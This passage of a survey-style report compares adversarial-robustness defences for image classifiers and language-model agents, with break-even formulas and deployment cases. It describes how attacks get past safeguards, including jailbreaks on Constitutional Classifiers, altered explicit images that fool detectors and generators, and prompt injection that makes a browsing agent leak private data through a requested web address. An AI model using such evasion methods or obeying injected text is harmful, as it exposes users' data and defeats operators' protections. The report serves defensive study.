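Five of the eight defences leave the protected model's weights unchanged, and all five do extra work on each input, as almost any defence must if it doesn't change the model. The amount of extra work is harder to predict. At DiffPure's original speed, purifying a million small images one at a time would take a V100 graphics card about four months. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation once, then adds none when the model is used, provided the network stays the same size. Fenaux and colleagues consider provable defences, including randomized smoothing, often impractical because they require too much computation.

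Constitutional Classifiers fit this pattern worst. They leave the weights unchanged yet add only about 1% to the computation. Keeping the increase this small requires a probe, which only the model's operator can add.

### Small accuracy losses and weak tests

Distillation, MagNet on handwritten digits and Meta SecAlign all lose very little accuracy on ordinary inputs, and all looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. Distillation has both properties because it mainly hides gradients and leaves the network's decisions roughly unchanged, so clean accuracy hardly changes and the adversarial examples still exist.

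Image classifiers that have withstood stronger tests are usually less accurate on clean images. In Fenaux and colleagues' collection of ImageNet models, the 68 undefended models average 75.78% clean accuracy and the 17 defended ones average 71.66%. The two groups contain different networks, so the gap of about four points is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by adding a defence.

A small loss is a reason to look closely at the tests, but it doesn't prove that a defence is weak. SecPO, the later training method based on Meta SecAlign, caused no measurable loss of usefulness and cut an adaptive attack's success on AgentDojo to 8.8%. Among the eight rows, Constitutional Classifiers are again the main exception, since they caused few refusals on average and people spent more than a thousand hours attacking them. DiffPure is an exception in the other direction, since it lost six to eight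 points of accuracy and its first evaluation still greatly overstated its robustness.

### Fresh attacks and fixed ones

Adversarial training, which generates new attacks throughout training, has held up much better against adaptive attackers than Meta SecAlign, which trains on a fixed set. However, adversarial training was tested on images and Meta SecAlign on prompts, and these are too different for the comparison to isolate the effect of using new attacks.

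Fresh attacks can also be too weak to improve the network much. According to *Decoupling Direction and Norm*, when each attack takes only one step, the network can develop gradients that lead the attack to easy samples, and training on these has little effect. One remedy is to make the attack samples on other networks, whose gradients the training can't influence. Serban and colleagues report that this helps considerably against transferred attacks but gives slightly lower accuracy than standard adversarial training in the white-box setting.

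SecPO's success with a saved set of strong attacks also suggests that strength matters more than freshness.

Constitutional Classifiers also learn mostly from a prepared set, yet no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. This makes them the worst fit for a third pattern, most likely because their attackers had limited access. Most of the evidence for these patterns comes from image classifiers whose attackers could compute gradients, whereas Claude's users see only text. In the outside tests, attacks evaded an exchange classifier almost every time, which suggests that a skilled attacker can partly make up for limited access.

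### Guarantees with a narrow scope

Only smoothing and CaMeL come with guarantees. Smoothing's guarantee covers only changes up to a certain l2 distance, and Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note that the certified distances are typically smaller than changes people can't see. Serban and colleagues put a dash in the "Defeated" column for certified defences. This is sensible because no attack can defeat a correct proof within its scope, though attacks outside that scope may still succeed.

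CaMeL fits the pattern less well than smoothing does. Its guarantee has no perturbation budget and covers injected text of any length and wording, but it rules out only some kinds of harm. An injection may still redirect a payment the user asked for, which is a serious gap for a banking assistant. For an assistant with read-only tools, the guarantee covers most of what an attacker could make it do, although the assistant could still give false answers.

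### Combining defences

The defences have different weaknesses, so using several at once can stop more attacks, but only if they don't all miss the same ones. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks fool both filters, 10% still get past, and an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that fool both.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with an attacker who knew every component:

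- Feature squeezing compares the classifier's answers for the original image, a version with fewer colour levels and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if they differ too much.
- An ensemble of specialists combines a general classifier with others that each handle a group of easily confused classes.
- The last combination joins three detectors that different researchers had designed independently.

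The components of feature squeezing should complement each other, because reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. In its inventors' first tests, the combination detected attacked images with over 99% accuracy when the attacks ignored the defence.

He and colleagues first attacked each component separately on CIFAR-10. The attack needed an average l2 change of 0.214 without a defence and 0.205 with smoothing, so smoothing added no protection. Using fewer colour levels raised the change needed to 0.945, nearly twice the common budget of 0.5, although He and colleagues call this change imperceptible. They simply checked after each step whether the colour-reduced image also fooled the classifier, so the better gradient methods that came later would probably need a smaller change.

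The full combination was not much stronger than colour reduction alone, and fooling the three independent detectors together took hardly more change to the input than fooling the strongest of them. He et al. suggest this is because adversarial examples designed to evade one defence often evade others.

Two or three components may be too few. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes training many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combining their answers, for example by majority vote. It accepts that a small set rarely works against every attack but argues that a large and varied one can. The attack on MagNet gives some reason for doubt, since Carlini and Wagner fooled the defence by optimising against 32 autoencoders at once. Adding a defence can also do harm, as when diffusion purification lowered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

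Layered language-model systems provide better evidence for combining defences. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier did better together than either did alone, though the test used only saved conversations. In Google's calendar test on Gemini, special training and a warning in the prompt together stopped more adaptive attacks than either did alone, but most of the improvement came from the warning.

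These results contradict He and colleagues less than they seem to, because the attackers couldn't compute gradients through every layer. An attacker who sees only a refusal may not know which layer caused it, and repeated attempts can get an account banned. It also helps if the layers work in different ways. For example, CaMeL's policies check where a value came from and never interpret the text, so wording that fools the language model doesn't affect them.

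Secrecy can also make a mixture of defences more useful, because transfer attacks work best when the attacker's stand-in model matches the target. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, undefended stand-ins lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 points more than the best defended stand-in did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended stand-in lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than undefended ones did. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of model will receive the image may therefore prepare for the wrong one. This protection disappears if the attacker can find out which kind it is or test both versions.

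Defence layers that process images in similar ways can still fail together. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues took ten explicit photographs that two commercial detectors had flagged and three image generators had refused to edit. They altered the photographs so that public image-recognition models would identify them as a doll or a teddy bear. Both detectors then classed the altered images as neutral, and the generators accepted 70% to 100% of requests to edit them, depending on the generator and the toy. The researchers had no access to the internals of the detectors or generators.

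## Choosing a defence for a deployed system

For someone who runs a real system, the choice starts with what the system allows. Three practical limits can shorten the list of defences before anyone compares their robustness:

| The operator can't | This rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| retrain the model | adversarial training, fine-tuning against prompt injection | filters, purification, smoothing, CaMeL |
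| see inside the model | activation probes, detectors that read inner layers | defences that need only inputs and outputs |
| wait more than about a tenth of a second | DiffPure, smoothing with 100 or more copies | adversarial training, activation probes |

Whether a remaining defence is worth having depends on how common attacks are, how much harm each kind of error does and how much attackers can see.

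### How common attacks must be

Most published tests assume that either every input is an attack or none is. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, instead calculate how many inputs a classifier gets right when a fraction ρ of them are attacks:

share correct = (1 − ρ) · clean accuracy + ρ · robust accuracy

A defence usually lowers the first accuracy and raises the second. The two effects cancel when

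ρ = accuracy lost / (accuracy lost + robustness gained)

On CIFAR-10, the undefended network on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and practically no robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The defence therefore loses 1.10 points on clean inputs and gains about 73.71 on attacked ones, so the two networks make equally many mistakes when 1.10 / 74.81, or about 1.5%, of inputs are attacks. If attacks are rarer than that, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall.

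Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even point for Mądry and colleagues' early network at about 17%, so better training has made the defence worthwhile even when attacks are much rarer. But an operator who could otherwise use the best known CIFAR-10 classifier, with 99.50% clean accuracy, loses 5.82 percentage points of that accuracy by choosing the defence, which raises the break-even point to 7.3%.

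These figures treat all errors as equally bad. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the robustness gained counts k times as much:

| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | Break-even against RobustBench's undefended network | Break-even against the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 44% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 0.78% |
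| 100 | 0.015% | 0.079% |

The first row might apply to a photo app whose users can only make it misclassify their own pictures. The last row may be too cautious for a system that unlocks doors.

ρ is hard to estimate. Neither the operator nor the attacker usually knows it, and it can change once the defence is in place. Suppose an attacker wants to make money and loses only the cost of the attempt when one fails. Nearly every attempt works against the undefended network, so attacking pays whenever the reward exceeds the cost of one attempt. About 26% of attempts work against the defended network, so the reward has to be at least 3.8 times the cost. The defence may therefore deter some attacks completely, which the formula doesn't account for.

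The formula can also overstate how well a defence protects a system. An attacker who has a copy of the model can test many images on the copy and submit only those that fool it. The robust accuracy of 73.71% then offers little protection, unless the attacker has to use one particular image.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector has its own version of this problem. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90 of them. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

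| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 15% | 5.6 |

Both detectors catch 90% of attacks, but if a person spends two minutes on each alarm, the first needs about 336 hours of work and the second about 20. The first is worth running only if stopping an attack is worth more than the work of checking 111 false alarms. Many image detectors do worse than either. The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained rejects about 5% of clean images, which would mean 50,000 false alarms here.

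The same detector, with its 1% false positive rate, is far more useful during a wave of attacks. If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, it would raise 9,000 real alarms and 9,900 false ones. An operator could therefore run a sensitive detector in the background and act on its alarms only when their number jumps.

### What attackers can see

Most operators keep their model's weights secret, so they may hope that a defence that fails in white-box tests will still work for them. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) tested this on nine image defences. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken four of them in white-box tests, including k-winners-take-all and the detector from *The Odds Are Odd*.

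Mahmood and colleagues used two kinds of attacker. The first trains a stand-in model on the training images without querying the defended system. The second, an adaptive black-box attacker, has the same images but queries the defended system for their labels, so that the stand-in trained on them mimics the defence. Both attackers then run six standard white-box attacks on the stand-in and try the resulting images on the defended system.

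The table shows what each defence changed on CIFAR-10 when the adaptive attacker had all the training data. The figures are for the attack that worked best on the undefended network. This attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 (about 13/255). Without a defence, the network correctly classified 25.9% of attacked images and 92.8% of clean ones. Rejecting an attacked image counts as a success for the defence.

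| Defence | Accuracy under attack, change in points | Clean accuracy, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer zones, eight classifiers | +66.7 | −17.1 |
| Buffer zones, two classifiers | +49.3 | −7.7 |
| *The Odds Are Odd* detector | +31.9 | −21.4 |
| Random transformations, one | +13.9 | −7.1 |
| Random transformations, four | +18.4 | −17.7 |
| Random transformations, ten | +12.3 | −44.1 |
| Feature distillation (special JPEG compression) | +13.8 | −21.5 |
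| ComDefend (compresses and rebuilds the image) | +8.4 | −4.3 |
| Distribution classifier | −1.0 | −9.6 |
| Error-correcting codes | −3.0 | −3.7 |
| Ensemble diversity | −11.2 | +1.5 |
| K-winners-take-all | −12.4 | −5.3 |

Despite secrecy, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points, and some did worse than no defence. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, were similar, except that random transformations gained more than 25 points and the *Odds* detector didn't.

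Every defence that gained more than 25 points also lost a lot of clean accuracy. Buffer zones, the strongest defence, apply a different secret transformation to the image for each classifier and reject the image unless all the classifiers agree. If all errors are equally serious, the break-even formula implies that the version with eight classifiers would be worth using only if at least a fifth of inputs were attacks. Adding more transformations can also make a defence worse. Ten random transformations lowered clean accuracy by 44 points, compared with 7 for a single one, and protected slightly less.

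Rejecting images has a side benefit, because a rejected image gives the attacker no class label to train the stand-in on.

The number of training images the attacker had mattered more than most of the defences. The attack left the undefended network at 25.9% accuracy when the attacker had all the training images, 42.6% with half of them and 79.3% with 1%. An operator with private training data may therefore gain more from guarding it than from adding one of the weaker defences. But keeping the data private does nothing to stop attacks that rely on queries alone, which Mahmood and colleagues didn't test.

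Should an operator announce that its model has a defence? Fenaux and colleagues analysed this as a game between attacker and defender. The table shows the error rates that one transfer attack caused on ImageNet:

| Attacker's stand-in | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the operator announces a defence, the attacker picks a defended stand-in and causes a 36.41% error rate. If the operator instead keeps its choice secret and uses the undefended model about 22% of the time, the error rate is 36.07% whether the attacker's stand-in is defended or undefended. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

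Across nine attacks and two image datasets, keeping the defence's existence secret helped in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and a difference of only 0.18 points on ImageNet. An operator who discloses that a defence exists therefore loses very little protection, and probably gains more from letting outsiders test it.

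Whether to reveal which defence a model uses may matter more, but Fenaux and colleagues didn't study this. For example, attackers who knew the design of MELON, a prompt-injection defence, did clearly better against it than attackers who didn't.

### Planning for the defence to fail

The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the design of these defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because many machine-learning tasks have no method with proven security. It cites two theoretical results, that no detector built from a language model can block every forbidden output, and that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Neither result shows how hard such a prompt is to find.

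NIST still recommends testing before deployment, since blocking the easier attacks may mean that an attack takes more effort than most attackers will make. But it advises organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond testing. It deliberately doesn't prescribe how to choose them, and notes that there is usually no mathematically best trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The right measures depend heavily on the system, as three cases show.

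### A classifier bought from a vendor

Suppose an online marketplace rents a classifier to screen sellers' photographs for banned goods. The marketplace can't retrain the model or read its activations, and sellers can see whether a photograph passed.

The simplest step is to ask the vendor for an adversarially trained version, its robust accuracy, the perturbation budget and the name of the tester. If that version had the CIFAR-10 figures above and one photograph in a thousand were an attack, it would be worth using once a successful attack did about 15 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Missing a weapon or a counterfeit medicine probably does more harm than that.

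If the vendor has no such version, the alternatives are less attractive. Randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies per photograph would multiply the vendor's bill by 100. Heavy random transformations work badly unless someone retrains the classifier on transformed images, which the marketplace can't do.

Limiting how many photographs each account can submit is cheap and makes it harder for an attacker to train a good stand-in for the classifier. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, using the defended system's answers raised the attack's success rate by at least 20 percentage points against seven of the nine defences. The marketplace could also have a person check the riskiest categories, so that less depends on the classifier there.

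### A safety-critical vision system

A carmaker can retrain its models and read their activations, but it has very little time per image. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres a second. It would travel nearly 300 metres while DiffPure, at its original speed on a V100 graphics card, cleaned and classified one tiny CIFAR-10 image. Smoothing with 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, in which the car would travel about four metres. That delay might be tolerable for one image but not for a continuous stream. *ControlLoc* (2024) also describes certified defences as generally too slow for driving.

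Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for autonomous driving. Only eight proposed effective new defences, and few of those met all the practical requirements:

| Requirement | Papers that met it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Negligible delay | 4 |
| Negligible extra computing resources | 2 |
| No model training | 2 |
| No additional dataset | 3 |
| No new hardware | 7 |
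| Some test against adaptive attacks | 3 |

One defence met all six criteria. It checks whether an object found by a laser scanner fits the pattern of free space in the scan, so it does not protect cameras.

Shen and colleagues also found that only about a quarter of the studies they assessed had tested a complete driving system, in a real car or in simulation. A fooled detector doesn't always cause an accident, because the car may be too far away for the error to matter or its tracking software may tolerate a missed object. When they simulated attacks on stop signs under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole car. A carmaker should therefore count missed stops and collisions as well as misclassified images.

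Defending a model by randomly altering its input could cause more trouble than the attacks do. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the model that the driver-assistance system OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. This defence reduced the average error from 34 to 5 metres for cars within 20 metres, but changed it from +8 to −21 metres for cars 60 to 80 metres away. It caused a similar error at that longer distance when random noise was added instead of an attack, although such noise hardly affects the undefended model.

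The stop-sign results are harder to trust because random noise hurt detection more than a strong gradient-based attack did. That usually means the gradient-based attack isn't working properly.

*AD$^2$* (2026) presents a detector for attacks that interfere with a car's camera signal, but assumes the attacker doesn't know about the detector. It argues that adapting to the detector would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which is plausible but untested. It suggests switching to a backup controller when the detector raises an alarm. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second produces 72,000 an hour, so even a false positive rate of 0.05% would mean 36 false alarms an hour. To avoid these, the car would have to wait for several suspicious pictures in a row before switching, which gives a real attack more time.

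Adversarial training that includes physical changes such as stickers is probably the best starting point here, because it adds no delay. Cross-checks between sensors can help too, but NIST warns that combining several kinds of input doesn't automatically make a model more robust. It also warns that compressing a model for small devices by storing its numbers less precisely can make it less robust, so the carmaker should test the compressed version that runs in the car.

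### A language-model agent that reads web pages

Anyone who can publish a web page can attack an agent that browses the web, so the operator can't estimate ρ reliably. A single successful attack may also do serious damage. NIST suggests designing such systems on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes work. Two ways to do this, both used in CaMeL, are to give several models different permissions and to let a model reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces.

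Permission to open web pages can be enough for an agent to leak private data, even if it has no email or payment tools. Researchers have shown that an injected instruction can make a model request a web address that contains the user's private data, which sends the data to the site's owner. The operator therefore needs a policy on which addresses the agent may open and which data it may include in them.

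A filter's false positives add up over the pages an agent reads for a task. If the agent reads 50 pages and false positives are independent, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% per page interrupts about 40% of harmless tasks, while one with a rate of 0.05% interrupts about 2.5%.

The protection an agent needs depends on what it can access. If it only summarises public pages, a model trained against injections and a good filter may be enough, although a page could still add false claims to the summary or direct the user to a fake login page. An agent that handles email or money should use a design like CaMeL wherever it can plan its steps in advance, and should ask the user to confirm payments.

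Open-ended browsing is the hardest case because CaMeL requires the agent to plan its actions in advance, which is rarely possible when browsing. The safer option is to run the browsing agent without access to private files or accounts. This also works with a rented model, since it only requires changes to the surrounding software.
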